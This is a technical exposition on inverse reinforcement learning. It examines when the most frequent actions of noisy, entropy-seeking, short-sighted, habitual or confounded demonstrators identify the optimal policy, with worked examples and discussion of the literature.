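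The observer's assumptions can be tested when the reward has fewer free parameters than the choice probabilities it must fit. Demonstrations in two environments can make this possible, since Cao and colleagues note that there may be no single reward consistent with both demonstrators. Restricting the reward to a simple form can also make it possible. In the Deep Sea example, a bonus and a penalty can be fitted to the choices in any two on-course states, but there are ten such states. When the demonstrator chooses right on 97 per cent of visits to the last one, the fitted values predict that it will choose right on 91 per cent of visits with five steps remaining. The actual figure is 94 per cent, and a few hundred visits would be enough to detect the difference. The observer would then know that some assumption was wrong, but not whether it was the softmax rule or the assumed form of the reward.

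## When the demonstrator plans with a different value function

Counting actions recovers the optimal policy when the demonstrator ranks actions in the same order as Q*. Q* is the value of an action to an agent that makes no mistakes afterwards and weighs future rewards as the observer does. A demonstrator may use different values, for instance because it prefers to keep its options open or allows for its own later mistakes. It then applies the softmax rule to those values, so its most frequent action is the one with the highest value by its own measure. If that action is not optimal, more demonstrations make the observer more confident in the wrong action.

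### Demonstrators who value having options

Much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is a weight α times the entropy of the demonstrator's choice in each state, which is 0 if it always takes the same action and log A if it picks evenly among A actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the most popular formulation of the field. Its best policy is a softmax with 1/α in the place of β, but over "soft" values:

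Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)], V_soft(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s,b)/α).

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the soft form of the recursion, which combines the values of all actions in the next state instead of taking only the largest. A state is therefore worth more if it offers more good actions.

Suppose one action leads to a sure reward of 1 and another leads to a choice among ten equivalent actions worth 0.5 each. With no discounting, the second action has a soft value of 0.5 + α log 10, which exceeds 1 when α is above about 0.22 (own calculation, like the other worked figures in this section). At α = 0.3, the demonstrator takes the first action, which is better, only 35 per cent of the time. A demonstrator following a softmax over Q* with β = 1/α ≈ 3.3 would take it 84 per cent of the time.

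The usual argument for the model starts from the fact that many policies can match a demonstrator's average behaviour on the features that an observer records. Gleave and Toyer explain that the method picks the one with the highest entropy because it assumes the least beyond the data. This argument does not require people to choose at random for its own sake, which few would say they do. Economists reach the same formula with dynamic discrete choice models, in which the errors of the random utility model are temporary tastes and the agent expects new ones at every step. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if these tastes are Gumbel-distributed, the softmax rule and the recursion are the same as in the maximum-entropy method, apart from a constant. Ten options are then worth more than one because the agent will probably like one of the ten when the time comes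 to choose.

If those tastes are real, the demonstrator is right to prefer the ten options, and the choice is a mistake only by the standards of an observer who does not share them. If they are just errors of judgement, nobody gains from having more of them.

The entropy bonus does not cancel in Deep Sea, even though every state offers the same two moves. At α = 0.2, which corresponds to β = 5, the demonstrator moves right at the start in only 49 per cent of episodes, compared with 80 per cent under a softmax over Q*. A demonstrator that values randomness has to give some of it up at every step on course to keep the final reward in reach, whereas off course it can act almost at random. As a result, it values being on course after the first move only 0.006 more than being off course, when the true difference is 0.33. That gain is smaller than the 0.01 penalty for moving right, so the demonstrator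 slightly prefers to move left at the start. This reversal occurs once α exceeds about 0.15.

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give a starker example with a continuous range of actions. Half of the range leads to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, actions in the middle tenth of the range give a reward of 1 and all others give −20, while in the bad state every action gives −1. With α = 1, the bad state has the higher soft value, so the ideal softmax policy goes there about 58 per cent of the time. They also prove that adding states of this kind to any problem with continuous actions can make the entropy-maximising policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem, without lowering the true optimal policy's value.

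The same paper's experiments suggest that this happens in less contrived problems. Soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm with an entropy bonus, did worse than an algorithm without one at controlling a fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot in simulation. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, the soft actor-critic policy steered it further off. Values computed from the same data without the bonus were highest for braking and steering back. An observer who counted that agent's actions would have learned the wrong one when precision mattered most. On three other tasks, however, the bonus helped by keeping the learner from settling too early on a poor solution.

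Skalse and Abate leave entropy-maximising demonstrators out of their guarantee for optimal policies for this reason: they may choose suboptimal actions with high probability.

### A gap that is large enough

With finitely many actions, the distortion has a ceiling. The demonstrator could follow the optimal policy and collect no entropy at all, so Q_soft is never below Q*. Nor can it exceed Q* by more than the largest possible bonus from the next step onwards, which is α log A at each step. Discounted and added up, this comes to

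B = α (γ + γ² + …) log A = αγ log A / (1 − γ).

If Q* here is the value of the best action, that action therefore has a soft value of at least Q*, and every rival has a soft value of at most Q* − Δ + B. The best action remains the most probable one if Δ is larger than B. In an episode without discounting, B is replaced by α log A times the number of later steps. For the ten options, this gives the true threshold of 0.22. At the start of Deep Sea it gives 0.045, although the true threshold is about 0.15, because the calculation allows for a rival that leads to full entropy and a best action that leads to none.

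The condition is harder to meet when γ is close to 1. With four actions and α = 0.1, it requires a gap of 1.2 at γ = 0.9 and of 13.7 at γ = 0.99. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) states that the return of the demonstrator's policy, including its randomness, is at most α log A/(1 − γ) below the optimum. A small α therefore guarantees that the demonstrator is nearly optimal overall, even if its most likely action is wrong in some states.

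### Choosing among whole routes

Another common model applies the softmax to complete trajectories, so the demonstrator picks each one with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In a deterministic environment without discounting, this is the same demonstrator as the one who values entropy. Under the soft rule, an action has probability exp((Q_soft − V_soft)/α), where Q_soft is the immediate reward plus the V_soft of the next state. When these probabilities are multiplied along a trajectory, the V_soft terms of successive states cancel, leaving only the total reward and a constant for the starting state. Gleave and Toyer prove this equivalence for a fixed starting state.

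This makes the preference for options easy to see. In the ten-option example, ten of the eleven routes begin with the worse action. At α = 0.3, the one good route is 5.3 times as likely as each of the others, but the other ten are more likely in total.

People do not seem to count routes in this way. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, asked online participants to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Other participants saw two more paths on the right, similar to the first and equally long. The trajectory model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent, but it was 41 per cent. As with Debreu's second bicycle, near-duplicates add less to a choice than the softmax formula implies. The comparison included only 37 people, which was enough to reject the trajectory model but too few to measure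 how much duplicates count. *LESS is More* proposes a model that gives less weight to a route the more it resembles others. That model predicted 47.5 per cent, and the data did not contradict it.

The two models make different predictions when outcomes are partly random. Gleave and Toyer describe a traveller who can reach a goal worth 1 by a sure two-step path or try a shortcut that ends half the time in a state worth −100. A trajectory model that multiplies in the transition probabilities treats the shortcut's lucky outcome as something the traveller can choose, with a small penalty of log 2. If the traveller discounts steeply enough, this model predicts the shortcut, although its expected value is far lower than that of the sure path. The soft recursion avoids this error because it averages over outcomes before the demonstrator chooses.

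### Demonstrators who allow for their own mistakes

A cautious demonstrator may have the opposite bias. Suppose it can take a sure 0.8 or walk onto a ledge, where the right move earns 1 and the wrong one loses 10. An agent that makes no errors should take the ledge. At β = 0.3, however, the demonstrator would make the wrong move there 3.6 per cent of the time, which lowers the ledge's average value to 0.61. If it knows it makes these errors, it takes the sure route slightly more often than the ledge, on 51.4 per cent of visits. After about 4,900 visits, that share would be two standard errors above an even split, and the observer would be wrongly confident that the sure route is optimal.

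The demonstrator slips so often that it is right to take the sure route, and a copy with the same error rate should take it too. The problem is that the observer plans to remove the errors but keeps a choice that made sense only because of them. On the ledge itself, the correct action is still by far the most common, so counting identifies it, but the resulting policy never reaches the ledge to use it. Above β = 0.36, the demonstrator expects few enough slips that the ledge becomes its most common choice.

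Papers also use the name "Boltzmann-rational" for this demonstrator. In *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), the value of a state is the average value of the demonstrator's own softmax choices there, rather than the value of the best action. A result about one kind of Boltzmann-rational demonstrator may therefore fail for the other.

This model is closely related to McKelvey and Palfrey's agent quantal response equilibrium, which treats each decision point as a separate player. Players make noisy choices and expect the other players to do the same. In the logit version, choice probabilities follow the softmax rule. When only one person is in the game, the other players are that person's later selves, so the equilibrium describes the demonstrator on the ledge, who expects their own later choices to be noisy.

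Cliff walking is a textbook example from reinforcement learning in which an agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff. The shortest path runs along the edge. Q-learning estimates the values of error-free play and learns that path. Sarsa estimates the value of the policy it is actually following, including random exploratory moves, and learns a longer path further from the drop. An observer who counted how often a trained Sarsa agent made each move would recover this longer path.

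The table compares the three kinds of demonstrator. The alternative is a guaranteed 1 in the first column of figures and a guaranteed 0.8 in the second.

| Demonstrator | Value it puts on the ten options (β = 3.3) | Value it puts on the ledge (β = 0.3) | Moves right at the start of Deep Sea (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over Q* | 0.5 | 1 | 80% |
| Values entropy, with α = 1/β | 1.19 | 1.12 | 49% |
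| Allows for its own errors | 0.5 | 0.61 | 61% |

The entropy-valuing demonstrator values the ledge above any return that can be earned there, while the ten options don't change the cautious demonstrator's valuation. In Deep Sea, the cautious demonstrator's most likely action at the start is still the correct one, but by a smaller margin, so it takes about 72 observed choices there to reach the confidence that seven give with a softmax over Q*.

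The cautious demonstrator's modal action is also optimal whenever the gap exceeds B, with 1/β replacing α in B. A softmax choice among A actions is worth on average at most log A/β less than the best action, and adding this loss over later steps shows that the demonstrator's values lie between Q* − B and Q*.

### Demonstrators who weigh the future differently

Both of these distortions come from the noise and fade as the demonstrator becomes more precise. But a demonstrator who gives less weight to later reward than the observer does can choose wrongly even when perfectly precise.

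At the start of Deep Sea, a demonstrator with a discount factor below about 0.77 prefers to go left, because the distant bonus no longer outweighs the penalties. A demonstrator that gives full weight to the next nine steps and ignores everything beyond them also prefers left, because the bonus depends on the tenth. This second demonstrator goes left 51 per cent of the time at β = 5 and 99 per cent at β = 500. When noise takes it right, the bonus falls within its nine-step horizon, and right is its most likely action from then on. The counting estimator therefore recovers the correct action in every reachable state except the first, and the resulting policy never wins the bonus.

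Chan and colleagues show a similar case on a five-by-five grid with slippery ice, where a larger reward lies beyond a hole and a smaller one is nearer. A fully rational agent goes around the hole to the larger reward, while an agent that plans five steps ahead settles for the smaller one. An observer who assumes the second agent is noisy but far-sighted concludes that the two rewards are worth nearly the same.

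An observer who knows how short-sighted a demonstrator is can still learn about its reward from its choices. In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, drivers with four different reward functions all merged in much the same way when they planned seven steps ahead, so an observer could infer almost nothing about the reward from their behaviour. When they planned only three or five steps ahead, the drivers who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, while the others still merged.

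A demonstrator's preferences can also change as time passes. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and slowly later. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that much behavioural research finds this describes people better than exponential discounting. They show how preferences can reverse using the example of a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person prefers buying a membership to going home. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they prefer going home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

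Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of dealing with the conflict. A resolute agent sticks to the preferences it had at the start. A naïve agent makes a new plan at every step and fails to foresee that it will abandon it. A sophisticated agent foresees its later choices and plans around them. Each has a softmax version, and the modal actions differ:

| Demonstrator | Usual first choice | Usual choice with a membership | Undiscounted reward from the modal actions |
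|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | buy | exercise | 13 |
| Naïve | buy | go home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | go home | go home | 0 |

The counting estimator recovers a policy of paying for the gym and never using it from a naïve demonstrator, and this policy is not optimal for these rewards at any exponential discount rate. A resolute demonstrator's preferred action in a state can depend on when it arrives there, so the observer needs a separate tally for each step.

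Skalse and Abate prove that an observer can fail to recover the optimal policy even with unlimited data, by inferring the reward with the correct model of the demonstrator's discounting and then planning with an exponential rate. Suppose the naïve person's reward were instead 1 for buying the membership and −1 for exercising, with no later benefit. Buying would again be worth 1 more than going home, and exercising 1 less, so the softmax choices in both states would be the same as before. Under the original reward, the person wants to get fit but keeps putting it off. Under the new one, they like buying memberships and dislike exercise. With no discounting, they should exercise under the original reward and go home under the new one.

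The theorem covers all three kinds of agent and nearly every environment whose episodes have a limited length. For any true reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting at rate γ, unless the demonstrator weights the next step exactly γ times as much as the present one. Even then, the ambiguity remains in some environments if the demonstrator's later weights do not follow the exponential pattern. As before, restricting the reward to plausible forms could rule out the other reward.

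### How far the values can differ

One condition covers all these demonstrators, and also those with mistaken beliefs about what their actions are worth. If the demonstrator's values differ from Q* by at most ε for every action in a state, the best action's value is at most ε too low and any other action's value is at most ε too high. So when the best action's Q* value exceeds every other action's by more than 2ε, the demonstrator still values it most. Under a softmax with any positive β, the demonstrator then chooses it more often than any other action.

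Only differences between values within a state affect choices, so we can shift all the demonstrator's values in a state by the same constant before applying the 2ε condition. The entropy bonus raises values by between 0 and B, so subtracting B/2 leaves an error of at most B/2. With ε = B/2, the 2ε condition becomes the earlier requirement that the gap exceed B. The figures below come from the same reasoning for an observer with γ = 0.9, four actions and rewards between 0 and 1.

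| How the demonstrator differs | Sufficient gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values entropy with weight α | αγ log A/(1 − γ) | 0.62 at α = 0.05 |
| Allows for its own errors | γ log A/(β(1 − γ)) | 0.62 at β = 20 |
| Discounts at a lower rate γ′ | 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ′) | 0.91 at γ′ = 0.89 |
| Ignores reward beyond h steps | γ^h/(1 − γ) | 0.42 at h = 30 |

Gaps this large are sufficient but often unnecessary. A discount rate of 0.89 instead of 0.9 will seldom reverse a choice, because it usually lowers the value of both actions by similar amounts. But when the condition holds only narrowly, counting becomes slow, because the demonstrator's own gap may be as small as Δ − 2ε and the number of visits needed grows with the inverse square of that gap. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.4, a demonstrator with a small β may have to visit a state 25 times as often as one who uses Q*.

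Even if the condition fails and the modal action is wrong, its true value is within 2ε of the best action's. The loss at each step is therefore small when the demonstrator's values are nearly right, although losses add up over successive steps.

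## Errors that more demonstrations do not average out

A demonstrator's most frequent action can be suboptimal even if the demonstrator plans correctly and discounts future rewards as the observer does. The demonstrator may act from habit, misjudge what its actions are worth, or respond to something the record leaves out. The observer can also make a suboptimal action the most frequent one in the data by pooling demonstrators with different goals or counting different actions as one.

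### Habits and defaults

A demonstrator with a habit leans towards some actions whatever they are worth. A simple model is

π(a|s) ∝ p0(a) exp(β Q*(s,a)),

where p0(a) is the probability that the demonstrator would choose a if value played no part. The odds of the best action over a habitual one are then exp(βΔ) times the ratio of their p0. If the habit favours the worse action four to one, the best action is more frequent only when βΔ exceeds log 4, or about 1.39. At β = 5, this requires a gap of at least 0.28 (own calculation, like the other worked figures in this section).

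At the start of Deep Sea, the value gap between going right, the better action, and going left is barely large enough to outweigh a four-to-one habit of going left. With β = 5, the demonstrator goes right 80 per cent of the time without the habit and 51 per cent with it. The observer then needs about 16,000 choices, instead of seven, for the share going right to be two standard errors above 50 per cent. If the habit is five to one, that share falls to 45 per cent and the counting estimator converges on the wrong move.

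A habit has the same effect as adding (log p0(a))/β to the value of each action. Favoring one action over another four to one out of habit can therefore lose at most (log 4)/β in value in a single state, and the effect is smaller when the demonstrator is more precise.

The formula also describes people who save effort sensibly. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive it for someone who is unsure what the options are worth and can pay to find out. The cost is proportional to the reduction in uncertainty, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the person has to ask. Let c be the unit cost, v(a) the payoff of action a in the present situation, and p0(a) the share of all situations in which the person chooses a. For a given p0, the best choice probabilities P(a) maximise

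Σ_a P(a) v(a) − c Σ_a P(a) log[P(a)/p0(a)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives P(a) ∝ p0(a) exp(v(a)/c), so 1/c takes the place of β. The ordinary softmax rule is the special case in which p0 is uniform because the person had no reason beforehand to favor one action over another.

Suppose action A yields a reward of 1 and action B yields 0 on 65 per cent of occasions, and the rewards are reversed on the rest. With c = 1, the person's best strategy is to take A on 82 per cent of all occasions, including 63 per cent of those on which B is better. An observer who tallies the two kinds of occasion separately will still conclude that A is better in both. If A were better on more than 73 per cent of occasions, the person would always take it without gathering any information.

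People seem to fall back on actions they use often. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) had 200 online participants learn which of three keys to press for each of several pictures. Participants were biased towards keys they pressed often across all the pictures, and the bias grew with memory load. Under time pressure, their choices depended less on the picture. The ordinary softmax rule predicts no such bias, since it gives equally bad keys the same probability.

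An observer who knows p0 can correct for it by dividing each action's observed frequency by its probability under p0 and choosing the action with the largest ratio. When B is better, the ratio is about 0.8 for A (0.63/0.82) and about 2.1 for B (0.37/0.18).

Finding p0 is harder. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) uses a model in which p0 equals the action's overall frequency across states, so an observer could estimate it from the demonstrations. But dividing by this frequency can mislead the observer if the demonstrator has no habit. Suppose an ordinary softmax demonstrator takes A 60 per cent of the time in one state, where it is slightly better than B, and 90 per cent of the time overall, because it is much better elsewhere. Dividing by the overall frequencies gives 0.67 for A and 4 for B, so the observer wrongly concludes that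 B is better in that state. It is safer to estimate p0 from independent evidence, such as the demonstrator's choices between actions known to be equally good.

No correction helps with an action the demonstrator never considers. Matějka and McKay show that it can be optimal to ignore an option completely, even if it might be the best. Liu and Gershman describe evidence that people think of only a few actions, mostly ones that are useful in many situations. An action with p0 = 0 never appears in the demonstrations, so they contain no evidence of its value.

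### Mistaken values

A demonstrator may also be wrong about what its actions are worth. Hao and colleagues model this with a "knowledgeability" parameter λ. The demonstrator values each action at Q* plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1/λ, then applies the softmax rule to those values. Their error bound does not cover this case because the proof assumes that the demonstrator knows Q* exactly.

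The random utility model also adds an error to each value, but it draws a new one for every choice, so the errors average out. Here the demonstrator keeps the same error on every visit. With two actions, the difference between the two errors has standard deviation √2/λ. The demonstrator prefers the worse action if this difference outweighs the gap, which happens with probability

Φ(−λΔ/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At λ = 2 and Δ = 0.5, the probability is 24 per cent. More choices by the same demonstrator bring the counting estimator's chance of error closer to this floor but not below it. Raising β doesn't lower the floor either, because a more precise demonstrator follows its mistaken preference more consistently.

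The problem grows with the number of actions, since the demonstrator has more chances to overrate one of them. If nine actions are each worth 0.5 less than the best, a demonstrator with λ = 2 prefers one of them to the best action 66 per cent of the time. The problem also grows with the length of the task. If each of ten states has two actions whose values differ by 0.5, and errors are independent across states, the demonstrator prefers the better action in all ten only 6 per cent of the time.

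In a two-action choice, the expected loss from a fixed error is Δ × Φ(−λΔ/√2), which is at most about 0.24/λ. Recording more choices does not lower this limit, though it does lower the worst loss from sampling error.

The remedy is to observe more demonstrators. Each is more likely to prefer the better action than the worse one, so if their errors are independent, Condorcet's argument applies to the demonstrators instead of their individual choices. The table gives the chance that most of them prefer the worse action at λ = 2 and Δ = 0.5, assuming the observer has watched each one long enough to know which action it prefers.

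| Number of demonstrators | Independent errors | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 9 | 4% | 18% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 17% |
| Without limit | approaches 0 | approaches 16% |

Demonstrators may share errors if they had the same teacher or read the same misleading instructions. In that case, adding more demonstrators helps little, as the last column shows. Demonstrations from nine people trained separately are more useful than those from any number of people trained together.

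*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) starts from a similar observation, that people are consistent, so their past actions help predict their future ones. It assigns probabilities to whole policies according to their expected return, instead of treating each action as an independent random choice. An observer can then learn from a person's early actions which policy that person follows. This improves predictions of the person's later actions, including habitual mistakes, but it does not identify which actions are mistakes.

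A demonstrator can also know what matters and still neglect part of it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The paper's model gives each feature of the task its own rationality parameter, which measures how much care the demonstrator takes over that feature.

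Suppose the direct route gains 1 for being short but loses 3 for passing the laptop, so the longer route is better by 2 overall. If the demonstrator has β = 2 for length and 0.2 for the laptop, the log-odds of the direct route are 2 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, and the demonstrator takes it 80 per cent of the time.

From the choices, an observer can infer only the product of a feature's importance to the person and the care they took over it, so the observer cannot tell whether the person forgot the laptop or did not mind about it. Merker and colleagues have the robot look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, say which of them it is unsure about, and request new demonstrations that pay attention to them. This works if people can correct the neglect once the robot points it out, but a person who holds a mistaken belief about the laptop would presumably repeat the error.

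### Information missing from the record

Suppose the demonstrator can see whether some condition holds and the observer cannot. When it holds, in 60 per cent of cases, left is better than right by 1. In the other 40 per cent, left is worse by 5. A demonstrator with β = 5 goes left in 99 per cent of the favourable cases and almost never in the others, so left makes up about 60 per cent of the recorded choices. For someone who cannot see the condition, however, left is worse on average by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4.

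The counting estimator always goes left, so it loses 1.4 per decision compared with always going right. A behavioural clone loses 0.83 because it goes right 40 per cent of the time.

The demonstrator makes almost no mistakes here, but counting its choices still fails because every case counts equally, however much is at stake. Counting would work better with a less precise demonstrator. Below a β of about 1.6, the demonstrator often chooses right by mistake when little is at stake but still usually avoids left when left would lose 5, so right becomes its most frequent choice.

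*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the example of drones that film highway traffic from above. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also takes into account. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always earns a reward of 1, while a policy that exactly matches the driver's choice frequencies earns 0.5. No other policy based on the footage would do better, because the tail light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the footage shows.

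Missing information does this damage only if it affects both the demonstrator's choice and the reward. If the driver reacted to the tail light but it made no difference to the reward, copying would succeed. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim give an exact condition for a single decision, where the imitator knows which variables influence which, but not how strongly. The imitator can be sure of matching the demonstrator's reward if and only if the variables available to it include a set that accounts for every connection between action and reward other than the action's own effect.

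Sometimes an imitator can use another variable in place of the missing one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes a driver who hears car horns that the recording leaves out. An imitator with side cameras can still reproduce the driver's decisions perfectly. Without the side view, every policy earns 0.5 on average, while the driver earns 1.

In the left-or-right example, the observer can identify the better action from an imperfect signal of the hidden condition if the signal is reliable enough. If the signal matches the condition 90 per cent of the time and the observer tallies choices separately for each reading, the most frequent choice in each tally is the better action. If the signal matches the condition only 75 per cent of the time, left is still the most frequent choice when the signal is favourable, but right is slightly better on average.

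Earlier states and actions in an episode can give clues to what the expert saw but the data omit, so *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) lets the learned policy depend on the whole history. The paper also considers disturbances that neither the expert nor the observer can see. In its example, airline staff set profit margins using seasonal patterns that are missing from the data, and fluctuating operating costs also affect prices. If high costs persist, high prices tend to follow high prices, and a cloned policy reproduces this pattern as if the staff had intended it.

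Their solution uses the fact that such disturbances eventually fade. If today's disturbance is independent of everything that happened at least k steps ago, then the recorded action should equal the intended action on average, given only that older history. The method searches for a policy that meets this condition. It needs an upper limit on k and assumes that the disturbance adds to the intended action. It becomes less reliable as k grows, because older history is less informative about the present state.

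This method is meant to recover the expert's average action given the history. It removes the effect of the disturbance but would not correct the left-or-right example, because the expert's average behaviour is itself misleading when the history contains no clue.

A more direct remedy is to have the demonstrator act without the extra information. A softmax demonstrator with β = 5 who knew only how often each condition occurs would see a gap of 1.4 in favour of right and choose it 99.9 per cent of the time.

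Even this answer depends on how common the conditions are, because left would be the better choice for someone who could not see which condition held if the favourable one occurred in more than five cases out of six. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that imitation is not identifiable when the reward depends on the hidden condition and the condition's distribution differs between the demonstrations and the learner's own setting. An observer then needs to know the new distribution or see some rewards.

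### Pooling different demonstrators

Demonstrations often come from many people. Pooling their choices is safe if the people differ only in β, but giving every choice equal weight wastes information, because a careful person's choice is stronger evidence than a careless person's. With two actions that are equally likely to be the better one beforehand, a choice by a demonstrator with parameter β multiplies the odds that the chosen action is better by exp(βΔ). The best weight for each choice is therefore proportional to β, and one choice at β = 10 gives as much evidence as ten matching choices at β = 1.

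People with different goals may differ in the action they choose most often. The left-or-right example also applies to a group in which 60 per cent of people prefer left by 1 and the rest prefer right by 5. Left receives the most votes, although right is better on average.

The result can also depend on how precise the demonstrators are. Suppose half of them value actions A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.9 and 1. At β = 1 the pooled shares are 30, 40 and 30 per cent, so the observer picks B, which is almost as good for each group as its favourite. At β = 10 the shares are 37, 27 and 37 per cent. If one group is then slightly larger, the observer picks that group's favourite, which the other group values at 0.

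Copying the most frequent action in each state can also lead to a goal that was not the most common among the demonstrators. Suppose 40 per cent of drivers are going to the airport, 35 per cent to the harbour and 25 per cent to the stadium. Drivers bound for the airport turn right at the first junction, and the others turn left and separate at the next one. This means 60 per cent of drivers turn left at the first junction, and 58 per cent of those then head for the harbour. An observer who copies the majority at each junction ends up at the harbour, although more drivers went to the airport.

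If the record shows who made each choice, the observer can model each demonstrator separately. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) proposes a method called IRLEED, which assumes that each person has their own β and a reward made up of a shared part and a personal deviation. The method estimates all of these together by repeatedly comparing what each demonstrator did with what the model predicts. It uses any mismatch to adjust both that person's deviation and the shared reward, and people with a higher β have more influence on the shared part. If the model scores higher than a demonstrator on that demonstrator's own estimated reward, the method lowers that person's β.

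By contrast, standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches the average features of the pooled demonstrations, as if one expert had produced them all. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of those features and each demonstrator supplies the same number of demonstrations, the resulting policy earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward.

IRLEED is not guaranteed to find the true reward, because adding any amount to the shared reward and subtracting it from each demonstrator's deviation leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. The shared reward could even be zero, with each demonstrator pursuing a separate goal. The practical version penalises large deviations, which favours a shared reward close to what the demonstrators have in common. This is reasonable if their biases differ and roughly cancel out, but a bias that they all share becomes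 part of the estimated goal. IRLEED also uses the soft values discussed in the previous section, which favour keeping options open.

In tests, the method usually outperformed methods that ignore differences between demonstrators, including when simulated demonstrators had biased rewards. Beliaev and Pedarsani also trained it on two Atari games, using recordings of a trained program and of skilled human players. The human recordings came from web browsers and differed from the simulator in colour and timing.

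| Average score | Space Invaders, program only | Space Invaders, program and humans | Qbert, program only | Qbert, program and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRLEED | 768 | 910 | 8,049 | 9,336 |
| Same algorithm without the demonstrator model | 754 | 755 | 8,092 | 8,182 |

The human recordings helped little until the algorithm treated the two sources separately. On their own, they gave poor results with either version of the algorithm. In a simulated hopping task, IRLEED learned more from a mixture of good and bad demonstrations than the plain algorithm did, but less than it learned from the good ones alone.

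### Grouping similar actions

When there are many possible actions, such as steering angles, an observer may sort them into a few groups to get enough observations of each group. This can reverse which group appears better, because under Luce's axiom (the independence of irrelevant alternatives), every extra action attracts its own share of a softmax demonstrator's choices, even if it hardly differs from an existing one.

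The demonstrator chooses a group of m equally good actions m times as often as any one of them, and more often than the best action whenever m is greater than exp(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in value between the best action and each action in the group. Suppose the best action is worth 1, ten similar ones are worth 0.6 each, and β = 5. The demonstrator takes the best action 42 per cent of the time and each of the others 6 per cent, so an observer who counts each action separately identifies the best one. An observer who treats the ten as one action sees it chosen 58 per cent of the time and wrongly concludes that it is the best.

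Dividing each group's count by its size corrects this example, but not all others. If the best action shares a group with nine worthless ones, that group's average count falls below the mediocre group's. It is safer to count individual actions where the data allow it, and otherwise to group only actions of similar value.

People may not follow the softmax rule when options are near-duplicates. The route-choice experiment by Bobu and colleagues suggested that people tend to treat such options partly as one. Matějka and McKay show that the rationally inattentive chooser in their model treats duplicates entirely as one option if it knows in advance that they have the same payoff.

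When a demonstrator treats similar actions as one option, the action they take most often can be the wrong one to infer as optimal. Suppose ten nearly identical actions are worth 1 each and a different one is worth 0.8. A demonstrator with β = 5 who sees the ten as one option chooses from that group 73 per cent of the time, but takes each member only 7 per cent of the time. They take the worse action 27 per cent of the time, more often than any other single action. An ordinary softmax demonstrator would take each of the ten 10 per cent of the time and the worse action 4 per cent.

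The correct way to count therefore depends on how the demonstrator divides up the options. The model of Bobu and colleagues covers cases in between by dividing each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options there are. An observer who knows that measure can multiply the counts by it, which puts the ten good actions back in the lead. The observer must still decide how similar two options must be to count as one, and Bobu and colleagues set this from how the available options are spread out, not from how people group them.

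## When behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

The habits and false beliefs described in the previous section are errors only relative to what the demonstrator wants. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the errors has to infer both from the same choices. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. This behaviour fits a student who wanted to finish sooner and underestimated the work, but it also fits one who wanted to finish even later and overestimated it.

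### One policy, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) turns this problem into a general argument. It describes a demonstrator by a reward function R and a planner, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the demonstrator's skill and biases. An observer with unlimited data knows the policy exactly and looks for pairs of planner and reward that produce it.

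Every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and return the observed policy regardless. Some of the pairs that fit are very simple:

- The demonstrator cares about nothing and carries out a fixed policy.
- The demonstrator earns 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
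- The demonstrator loses 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

In Deep Sea, all of these fit an agent that goes right whenever it is on course, and none of them involves the bonus at the bottom.

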